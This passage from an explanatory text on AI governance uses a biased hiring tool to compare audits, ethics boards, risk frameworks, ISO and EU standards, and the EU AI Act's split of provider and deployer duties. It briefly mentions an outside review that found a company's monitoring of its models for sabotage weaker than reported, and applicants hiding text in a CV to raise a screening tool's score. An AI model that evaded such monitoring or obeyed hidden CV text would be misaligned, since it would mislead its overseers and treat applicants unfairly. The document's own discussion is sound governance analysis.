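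Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. METR saw them and, based on them, thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this judgment themselves, but without a reviewer who had access, they would not have known about METR's concern.

METR has several ways of limiting this problem. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted copy of the report and described the public redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from the omissions it notes, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. A review can also lead to corrections. After reviewing a different section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) issued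 a second version of that review, which took account of changes it expected the company to make.

### Independence, access and liability

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. *Null Compliance* cites a two-year experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013) on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a share of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Bias is harder to measure than pollution, but a regulator could organise audits of hiring tools in the same way and fund them with a levy on vendors.

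An independent auditor can't do much without access to the system. In New York, the employer hires the auditor but the vendor has the model and the training data, and usually neither the employer nor the auditor can inspect them. An employer can ask for access in its contract before it buys. A small employer may have too little bargaining power to get it, which is a good reason to put the duty on the vendor, as the EU does. Internal audits can also help, because a design history file gives an outside auditor a record to check.

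Auditors also need to face consequences for careless work. New York's law fines employers and employment agencies, but not auditors. An employer could sue over a poor audit if its contract allowed, but it may have been happy with a lenient one. The carer has no contract with the auditor and would probably struggle to prove that a better audit would have got her an interview.

A medical device scandal shows how uncertain a certifier's legal liability can be. In 2010 French regulators discovered that the manufacturer PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system, but EU rules did not generally require it to test the implants themselves. German courts rejected a patient's claim against it, while French appeal courts found it negligent. Under the AI Act, notified bodies must normally carry liability insurance.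 When a vendor assesses its own hiring tool, no notified body is involved, so applicants can bring claims only against the vendor and the employer.

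## Who inside an organisation is responsible for AI ethics?

If the carer sues the vendor, her claim is against the company, but particular people there chose to keep employment dates in the training data and to release the tool on a Friday. A company can publish principles without deciding who is responsible for such choices.

### Seven roles in two companies

The European expert group's 2019 guidelines list the departments that should help to assess an AI system and what each should do. Ayling and Chapman adapted the list in *Putting AI ethics to work*. They noticed that it left out users, customers and shareholders, so they added them, along with regulators, courts and marginalised groups. The list has seven roles inside a company. In the hiring case, they might involve these decisions:

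| Role | Task | Decision at the vendor | Decision at the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior management | Evaluates AI projects and rules on critical concerns | Whether to postpone the release | Whether to rank applicants by software at all, and which measure of fairness to use |
| Legal and compliance | Keeps internal policies in line with the law and the technology | Which laws apply to the tool | What to tell applicants |
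| Product team | Assesses each product and records the results | What the tool is for, and which uses to advise against | Where to put the cut-off (the recruitment manager's job here) |
| Quality assurance | Checks the assessments and takes bad results to someone more senior | Whether the tests on career gaps were good enough | Whether the first shortlists look wrong |
| Procurement | Makes an ethics assessment part of buying AI | Which language model or data to buy | What evidence to demand before signing |
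| Human resources | Finds the right mix of skills and people, and trains them | What engineers learn about discrimination | How to train recruiters to question the ranking |
| Developers and project managers | Assess ethics in their daily work and document the results | Whether to delete employment dates | Which parts of an application the tool receives (the IT technician's job here) |

At the employer, human resources has a conflict of interest. It should teach recruiters to question the ranking, but it also runs recruitment and saves 90 hours by relying on the ranking. Compliance would be a better choice to check the shortlists. Dividing the roles this way also requires a company large enough to have departments. At a vendor with twelve employees, the same engineer may build the tool, assess it and check the assessment.

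The list is least helpful when people disagree. If quality assurance wants two more weeks of tests and the product manager wants to release on Friday, the question goes to senior management, which also has sales targets to meet. Several frameworks try to organise the roles so that the decision doesn't depend on who happens to be present.

### NIST's four functions

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work by function instead of by department in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Of the four functions, *govern* covers the whole organisation, including its policies and who is accountable for what. The other three apply to particular systems: *map* means working out the context and the risks, *measure* means testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* means prioritising them and acting on them.

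At the vendor, governing could include a rule letting quality assurance delay any release by two weeks. The product team would map the risks by asking how employers use the rankings, and might learn that many stop reading after a fixed number of applicants. Engineers would then measure how often applicants with career gaps rank above that cutoff, and managers would decide whether to fix the tool, warn customers or withdraw it. The employer needs its own version of each function. It can't measure much before it buys the tool, but afterwards only the employer knows whom it interviewed.

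Assigning responsibilities by function suits a small firm better than assigning them by department, because one person can take on several functions. But the framework is voluntary and flexible by design, so two vendors can both say they follow it even if only one gives anyone the authority to stop a release. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, at least adds a check by an outside body.

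The framework is also changing. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a July 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for another on critical infrastructure. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". OCC (2026), a document from the US regulator of national banks, uses that term for the systems behind ordinary credit decisions and customer service, so it need not mean superhuman machines.

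Version 1.0 lists fairness as a characteristic of a trustworthy system. A vendor that tests for career gaps only because a government framework mentions fairness could lose its reason for testing if a new government changes the text. A rule adopted by the vendor's own directors is safer, although they can change it too.

### Three lines of defence

NIST's functions don't specify who checks whom. Banks and other large companies often assign these checks by dividing responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The first line is the people whose daily work creates the risk, and they have to manage it. The second is usually risk and compliance staff, who set rules, give advice and challenge the first line's decisions. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board of directors, so a manager cannot easily suppress its findings.

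At the vendor, the engineers and the product manager would have to test for the effect of career gaps themselves. Compliance would specify which tests to run and question odd results. The internal auditors might discover a year later that the engineers had run every test but nobody in compliance had read the results. At the employer, the recruiters and their manager would be the first line, which is another reason not to leave the checking to human resources.

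The OCC framework, which tells bank examiners how to evaluate banks' use of AI, has one component on governance and accountability and another on internal audit and independent challenge. A bank can therefore expect an examiner to ask about both areas, while a company that sells hiring software may never deal with an examiner.

How much three lines add over one depends on how independent they are of each other. Suppose each line misses a given fault one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than one time in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if the engineers, compliance and the auditors all rely on the same test, which compares the tool's rankings with past recruiters' decisions, they will overlook the same faults, and the chance that all three miss one stays close to one in five. The second line should therefore have at least one test of its own.

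### The hourglass model

Somebody also has to turn laws and public expectations into rules for the three lines to apply. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) describes this process as an hourglass. Demands from outside the organisation enter at the top, roughly from most to least binding: laws, then principles and guidelines, then pressure from groups such as customers and investors. In the middle, management decides what it wants AI for, which values it will hold to and how much risk it will accept. These decisions guide the daily work on each system at the bottom, which covers eight areas, including data, transparency and accountability.

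In the hiring case, a discrimination law and a complaint from a carers' charity would both enter at the top of the model. The vendor's management might then accept a slightly less accurate tool if it no longer penalises career gaps. An engineer would delete the dates and record the new version in a register of the company's AI systems. Setting up this register is among the first tasks in the model, and having one would have helped the auditors at AstraZeneca, who had no inventory to work from.

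Information also has to flow up to management, which cannot set limits for systems it doesn't know about. Some requirements can go straight to developers. For example, if a law requires certain documents for every high-risk system, developers can start writing them because management has nothing to interpret.

The middle layer of the model is the useful part, because laws and principles seldom specify how much accuracy a company should give up for fairness, and if management doesn't either, the engineer has to guess. The bottom layer is harder to recommend to a small firm, because the first two of its eight areas alone contain about thirty tasks. Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the model with companies and tested it with a large Finnish one in the financial sector, where people are used to regulation and paperwork. They checked it against the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, so anyone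 who uses it for compliance needs to compare it with the final law.

### Ethics as a service

A company that writes its own ethics rules and judges its own work can run into problems, but so can one that leaves both tasks to outsiders, who may impose standards that don't fit the product. *Ethics as a service*, by Morley and colleagues, proposes dividing the work as in cloud computing, where a supplier can provide a platform on which customers build their own software. An independent board would provide the platform, and the company's staff would adapt it to each product.

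| Task | Company does everything | Ethics as a service | Outsiders do nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code of ethics | Staff | Board | Outsiders |
| Decide what a principle means for this product | Staff | Staff | Outsiders |
| Choose the methods | Staff | Staff, from a list the board has approved | Outsiders |
| Review the product at each stage | Staff | Staff | Outsiders |
| Audit the result | Staff | Board | Outsiders |

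The board would write the ethics code with people whom the company's systems may affect, who would have a real chance to change the design. Board members would not be employees, but they would have access to documents, data and source code, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. The staff would review each system three times, asking first whether they are building the right thing, then whether they are building it properly, and after launch whether it still works properly. They would also publish who made each decision, when and why. In the hiring case, the board might require the vendor to define fairness and approve four ways of measuring it. The engineers would choose one and publicly explain their choice.

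This split seems sensible because the engineers know the product and the board has less to gain from a quick release. Its flaw is that the board audits a process it designed. If all four approved measures rely on biased records, the people best placed to notice are the ones who approved them. An auditor from outside the board would be a better check, but would cost more.

The proposal was also untested in 2021. Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with start-ups, was then running a partial pilot with an ethics board and consultations. Three of the paper's six authors worked there and a fourth chaired its ethics board, so the idea is supported by their reasoning but not yet by independent results.

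### Ethics boards: advice or a veto

Several large technology companies have set up some form of ethics board. Members typically include ethicists, lawyers, social scientists, data scientists and business leaders, according to the *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025), and some companies add outside advisers or people from civil society. Controversy over its members can end a board before it starts work. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members.

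In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) describe six jobs such a board could do: advise the directors, oversee releases, help to assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Advising the directors matters because many of them work part-time and depend on management for information. By interpreting principles, the board could settle a question for every engineer at the vendor, for example by ruling that "fairness" forbids penalising career gaps. The whistleblowing role would give an engineer somewhere to go if a manager threatened to dismiss them for delaying Friday's release. This role works only if employees know about it and trust the board, and a board that handled a report badly could make the engineer's position worse.

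Most people in these jobs can only give advice. Microsoft's Aether committee, for example, advises the company's leaders on AI. Meta's Oversight Board has more power, because its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding. A board with a veto over releases could stop the hiring tool until someone had tested it properly, while an advisory board could only recommend this and leave the decision to the directors.

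But a veto is useless if the board never sees the project. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for AI and policing technology for three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which effectively ended it. Axon later announced a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. Most obviously, the old board lacked a right to be consulted. A rule against announcing products in certain categories before the board had reported on them would have exposed the problem earlier, even if the report had been only advisory.

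DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee is a more encouraging case. Schuett and colleagues say it played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Many boards have had no real part in a decision about a major system. But AlphaFold was a scientific tool that DeepMind gave researchers for free, so the case is weak evidence that a committee could hold back a product the company was counting on for revenue.

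A veto also gives directors a reason to appoint agreeable members or to keep difficult projects off the agenda. A power to delay might work better. The vendor's board could delay a release for 30 days and give its reasons, and the directors could then overrule it only in writing. The directors would still make the final decision, but there would be a record that the board had warned them.

### Would an ethics officer help?

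An ethics board that meets every two months is too slow to help engineers with everyday questions. A full-time ethics officer could answer them the same day, and management would know whom to ask about progress. However, everyone else might then regard ethics as the officer's job alone.

Morley and colleagues worry that reviews done entirely by outsiders may weaken employees' ethical sense and skills and leave them feeling less responsible. Schuett and colleagues similarly warn that other teams that rely on an ethics board may assess risks less thoroughly, but think clear expectations and the right incentives could prevent this. Both predictions are plausible, but neither paper measures how much less careful people become.

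Appointing an ethics officer would do more harm than good only if it made engineers much less careful. Suppose the vendor's engineers miss 20% of serious faults, and a new officer catches half of whatever they miss. If the engineers stay as careful as before, 10% of faults get through. The appointment would make things worse only if the engineers became so careless that they missed more than 40%. It could also make things worse if the officer depends on the engineers' own reports, because careless engineers write poor reports and the officer then catches much less than half. An officer who can run or order tests is much less exposed to this problem.

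Making ethics everybody's job is not obviously better. Each person can assume that a colleague has dealt with it, and a manager with a deadline may not pass on the engineer's question about career gaps.

The closest thing to a real example comes from the CSIRO interviews, in which a project member told Sanderson and colleagues about a possible problem with personal data. The team contacted CSIRO's privacy officer, whose role was to confirm whether it was a problem, and then raised it with the client. Having a privacy officer evidently didn't stop this team from noticing the issue. But the interviews also suggested that projects tended to do a risk assessment once and then forget about it, so having a specialist to consult doesn't guarantee lasting attention. Privacy is also an easier case than fairness because the law is more specific about it.

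The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, offers a good model for an ethics officer's role. Under it, a data protection officer advises the organisation and monitors its compliance, reports to the highest level of management, and may not be dismissed for doing the job. The organisation remains responsible for obeying the law. An ethics officer at the vendor could similarly check that somebody had tested for career gaps, and delay the release if nobody had. The officer would need enough staff to do this and a bonus that doesn't depend on release dates. The product manager would still sign off the release and have to explain it if the carer complained.

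## What do standards and codes of practice add?

An ethics officer who checks whether somebody has tested for career gaps needs a rule about what counts as a proper test. The vendor can write the rule itself or adopt one from a code or standard that other companies also use. The value of a shared rule depends on who wrote it, whether anyone checks that companies follow it, and what happens to those that don't.

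| Kind | Who writes it | Who checks | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code, such as the ACM's code of ethics | A professional association | The association, usually after a complaint | At worst expulsion |
| Company code, such as the vendor's AI principles | The company | Its own managers, or an auditor it hires | Discipline inside the company; a false public promise can also break consumer law |
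| Government-backed voluntary code, such as the G7's Hiroshima code | Governments, or experts they appoint | Sometimes a regulator, often nobody | Bad publicity, and sometimes closer attention from a regulator |
| Technical standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or IEEE 7000 | Experts in a standards body | A certifier, if the standard allows certification and the organisation wants it | Loss of any certificate, and perhaps of customers |
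| Harmonised standard, such as EN 18286 | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | The provider itself or a notified body, and later regulators | No offence in itself, but the provider loses a legal advantage |

A contract can make a voluntary standard or code of practice binding. If the employer's contract requires the vendor to hold a certificate for a standard, the vendor breaches the contract by losing the certificate.

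### A test of the ACM code

The ACM's code of ethics for computing professionals includes duties to avoid harm and not to discriminate. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code affects decisions. They gave 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical problem, to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group, but found no observable effect.

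The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal, each had 84 people. With half of the control group choosing the more ethical answer to one scenario, a study of this size would have about a four in five chance of detecting a rise to 71% among those told to consider the code, but would probably miss a rise to 55%. Combining the 11 scenarios helps, but not enough to rule out a slight influence.

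The result still suggests that circulating a code is not enough to improve a company's decisions. It fits the meta-analysis Mittelstadt cites, in which codes made no discernible difference unless the organisation enforced them. But the participants answered questions about invented cases and had no manager to argue with. An engineer at the vendor who already objects to Friday's release might find it easier to refuse if she can point to her profession's code. The experiment did not test that use, which may be the more important one.

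### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can adopt the standard, so both companies in the hiring case could.

The vendor's directors would have to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and set objectives. Staff would assess the risks of the company's AI systems and decide how to treat them. They would also have to assess the consequences for individuals, including the applicants, and for society. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and information for customers. The vendor would have to compare its own measures with this list and justify any control it leaves out. It would then have to audit itself at planned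 intervals, report the results to management and correct whatever went wrong.

A vendor that wants a certificate hires a certification body, because ISO does not certify anyone itself. The body's auditors normally read the company's documents first to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and examine records to check whether it does what the documents describe. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

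Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. The general rules for certifiers already bar them from selling advice on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the audit team must understand AI and its risks, and that the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against these rules. For the first year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, certifiers had no finished standard specific to auditing AI management systems.

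The certificate covers the management system, not the product. Suppose the vendor tests how the tool treats career gaps, finds that it ranks carers lower, and records a manager's decision to accept this because fixing it would reduce accuracy too much. An auditor might question the reasoning, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum fairness ratio that the tool must meet. The certificate also applies only to the part of the company named in its scope. An employer that sees a certificate in a sales brochure should ask whether the scope includes the team that built the hiring tool, and should still ask for the test results.

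Holding the certificate doesn't establish compliance with the EU AI Act either. The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It concluded that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their purpose and in what they mean by "risk". ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Displacing the 18 carers from the top 200 may be a minor risk to the vendor's objectives, but the Act is concerned with the harm to the carers.

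### Europe's late standards

The Commission therefore needed new standards. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not give a method for measuring this. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies, were meant to provide the details. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21.

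If the European Commission is satisfied with a finished standard, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Providers who follow the standard then get a *presumption of conformity*, which means it is up to the authorities to disprove compliance, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A standard must be cited to have this effect. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, describes the belief that being harmonised is enough as a widespread mistake. Harmonised standards are voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, a provider may ignore them and interpret the law for itself, but then it gets no presumption of conformity.

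The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the experts started drafting while the legal text was still changing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026, the first deadline was April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. The Commission revised its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

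CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two organisations took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Anyone could still comment during the public enquiry, but if its outcome was positive, the national bodies would skip the final vote and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. The organisations aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. EU lawmakers gave the delay in the standards as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

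The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers who follow the standard are now presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

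Article 17 sets out those requirements. A provider needs written procedures for designing and testing its systems, managing data, monitoring systems after sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records, and it must define who is responsible for what. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's lifecycle, and names hiring among the high-risk uses. The vendor in the hiring case can adopt the standard now, before the rules for high-risk systems apply.

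Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 concerns how the provider works. A vendor that follows it will have a procedure for testing each new version of the tool, but needs guidance from elsewhere on which test results are acceptable. The standards closest to providing that guidance were still unfinished in October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists the drafts as they stood in July. The right-hand column gives examples of questions they might help the vendor answer.

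| Standard in development | A question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Which harms to applicants must the vendor look for? |
| Quality and governance of datasets | Are past recruiters' decisions good enough to train on? |
| Managing bias | How should the vendor measure the gap between men and women? |
| Logging | What must the tool record about each ranking? |
| Transparency | What must the vendor tell the employer about the tool's limits? |
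| Human oversight | How can recruiters notice and correct a bad ranking? |
| Cybersecurity | Could an applicant hide text in a CV that raises her score? |
| Conformity assessment | How does the vendor check all of this before selling the tool? |

The committee has also finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which could help the vendor write a job description for its ethics officer.

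### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language model the vendor might rebuild its tool on, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Developers of these models can instead use a three-chapter code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

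- **Transparency** covers the documentation that developers must keep about a model. Some of it is for regulators and some is for companies that build on the model, such as the vendor.
- **Copyright** requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for websites that have opted out of data collection.
- **Safety and security** applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must assess severe risks before release, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

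Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

One commitment in the longest chapter, on safety and security, requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. This is close to the three lines of defence, with the board added on top. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment much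 as a lawyer would a statute, from its wording, context and purpose, and adds a checklist. Although the code is voluntary, signatories need this analysis because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, checks whether they keep their commitments.

The Act lets developers use an approved code to demonstrate that they comply, but only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. In a dispute, a signatory to the code can present its safety framework and test reports as evidence, and the Commission may find them insufficient without having to overcome a presumption in the company's favour. In practice the difference may be small while the Commission both endorses the code and enforces the rules, because it would be awkward to penalise a company for following the code, though a court would be freer to disagree.

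The code also does little for the vendor's own tool. If the vendor rebuilds the tool on a signatory's model, the vendor should receive useful documentation, but the model's developer has promised nothing about how the tool treats carers.

### The Hiroshima code

In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on a code for developers of advanced AI systems. The code came out of talks begun under Japan's presidency and is named after Hiroshima, where the leaders had met that May. Its eleven actions include testing systems before and after release, reporting incidents, investing in security and labelling AI-generated content.

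At first, nobody could easily tell what companies that supported the code were doing to follow it. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework, a questionnaire on topics including risk assessment, security, transparency and governance. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Early participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC.

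The framework has no pass mark, and no independent auditor checks the answers. A company can describe an impressive review process without revealing how often that process has stopped a release. The reports are still more useful than a signature, because a journalist or customer can compare them with what the company later does. They would be better evidence if the questionnaire included requests for figures, such as the number of releases the company delayed for safety reasons in the past year.

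### Should standards bodies decide questions about rights?

For decades, EU harmonised standards have covered matters such as the flammability of toys. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act follows this product safety tradition, unlike the GDPR and the EU's other digital laws. As a result, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), harmonised standards are used for the first time to show compliance with fundamental rights. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects that private bodies dominated by industry are writing rules with legal effect.

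It searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they worked on JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Academics and think tanks accounted for 16%, and civil society for 9%. The Commission disagrees, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts.

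Neither figure is reliable, because people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn or answer questionnaires may not be typical. The two figures could also be compatible. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, the companies' share in the first count would fall from 55% to 38%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so an outsider can't tell whether it is fairer to count them with the companies or as independent.

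Head counts also don't show how companies gain influence. A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". A large company can also offer its internal policy as a first draft, while a carers' charity is unlikely to have such a policy. The emergency measures of 2025 may have increased this advantage, since they gave the late drafts to people who were already active.

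The Commission defended itself in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, arguing that turning law into specifications takes technical knowledge, much of which is in industry, and that companies are the main users of the result. Consumer, trade union, environmental and small business organisations also take part, with EU funding. The small business organisation leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. EU grants for all standards work, not just AI, average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Officials review each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

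These are real safeguards, but they are hard for outsiders to check. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants may not reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it did not have them. It also argued that agendas and minutes, unlike cited standards, are not part of EU law, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

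Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In April 2026 she wrote to the Commission that important issues remained, given the standards' legal status and possible effect on fundamental rights (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had still asked for more openness. Publishing the experts' employers and the consultants' clients would be an easy first step and would settle the argument about numbers.

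Even a balanced committee would have to decide how much bias is too much. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to specify a process instead of an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Under a standard like that, a tool that shortlists women at 70% of the rate for men could still comply. Such a standard would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's own checklist for reviewing standards, which calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

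A sensible division would leave the methods to experts and the limits to people who answer to voters. Engineers from industry are well placed to specify how to calculate a selection rate and how many applicants are needed for a meaningful result, but they have no special authority to decide whether 70% is good enough. The Commission could set such limits itself, because the Act lets it adopt "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

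A single limit for every employer and every job might be too crude. If five women apply, for example, one decision can change the ratio a lot. The standard on bias could instead require each provider to publish the limit it chose, its reasons and the names of the groups it consulted. A carers' charity could then object to a specific limit before any employer used the tool.

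## What must developers do, and what must deployers do?

A vendor's published bias limit describes the tool as the vendor tested it, but the effect on applicants also depends on how the employer uses it. In the employer's trial run, only six of the 240 applicants with a career gap reached the top 200, a quarter of the expected 24. If recruiters used the same model but read the top 600 instead, perhaps 48 would get through, two thirds of the expected 72.

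Laws on AI give vendors and employers different duties because the vendor chose the training data and can change the model, while the employer knows the job, the applicants and its recruiters' habits. Dividing the duties also saves time. If a thorough test for career gaps takes 40 hours, the vendor can do it once for 300 customers, who would otherwise spend 12,000 hours between them. But the vendor can't test where each customer's recruiters will stop reading.

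### Two sets of duties in the EU

The EU AI Act has the most detailed division. These are the main duties for high-risk systems, applied to the hiring case:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and use | Find and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle, including those from foreseeable misuse. *The vendor considers that employers may read only the top of the list.* | Follow the instructions for use. *If they call for reading a sample from below the cut-off, recruiters read one.* |
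| Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias. *The vendor checks whether past recruiters marked carers down.* | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. *The employer's application form asks for what the job requires.* |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation for regulators and instructions for deployers. *The vendor states how accurate the tool is and for whom it works badly.* | Use this information in any data protection impact assessment. *The employer asks what those limits mean for its applicants.* |
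| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep any logs it controls. *The tool records each ranking and the version that produced it.* | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months. *The employer can look up why the carer came 900th.* |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. *Recruiters can see the main reasons for a rank and change it.* | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. *A named recruiter may overrule the tool and has time to do so.* |
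| Accuracy and security | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and resist errors and attacks. *The vendor tests whether hidden text in a CV raises its score.* | No separate duty |
| Quality system | Keep written procedures for design, testing and changes. *No new version goes out without a test on career gaps.* | No separate duty |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents. *The vendor looks for the same problem at several customers.* | Monitor the system, and if it presents a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the regulator. *The employer counts how many carers recruiters invite to interview.* |
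| Information for people | Covered by the instructions for deployers | Tell workers and their representatives before using the system on staff, and tell people when it helps to decide about them. *The employer informs applicants, and staff who apply for promotion.* |

Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. A deployer that changes a system enough can become its provider.

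The vendor's list is longer, which is reasonable because most of it concerns things only the vendor can change. But the two lists are poorly connected. The employer has to monitor the tool on the basis of the vendor's instructions, so if these don't mention career gaps, the employer may never count the carers. The vendor has to analyse data from the tool's use, but the Act doesn't oblige employers to send routine figures. Both companies could therefore meet their duties without anyone noticing that only six carers got through. The vendor can prevent this by asking every customer, in the instructions and the contract, to report selection rates each quarter.

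Checking for bias against disabled people or ethnic minorities is harder, because the GDPR restricts the use of data about disability and ethnicity. Since July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has allowed but not required deployers to use this data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. The employer must first establish that less sensitive data would not be enough. It must also keep the data secure, delete it afterwards and not let other parties have it. The employer could therefore tell the vendor that disabled applicants rank lower, but could not send the records that would help the vendor find out why.

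### What applies now, and what the EU postponed

Almost none of the duties in the table apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Besides the missing standards, lawmakers gave the slow creation of national authorities as a reason. The European Parliament's timeline and the amendment give these dates:

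| Date | What starts to apply | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and a duty on AI literacy | Neither company may use AI to read applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models | The developer of any language model the vendor builds on must document it |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency about chatbots and deepfakes | If the tool chats with applicants, the vendor must make sure they know it is AI |
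| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child abuse material; marking of generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | An older version that writes paragraphs about applicants would probably have to mark them as machine-made |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses | The vendor's and the employer's duties in the first table |
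| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | Nothing |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | The vendor and any city council using an older version must comply |

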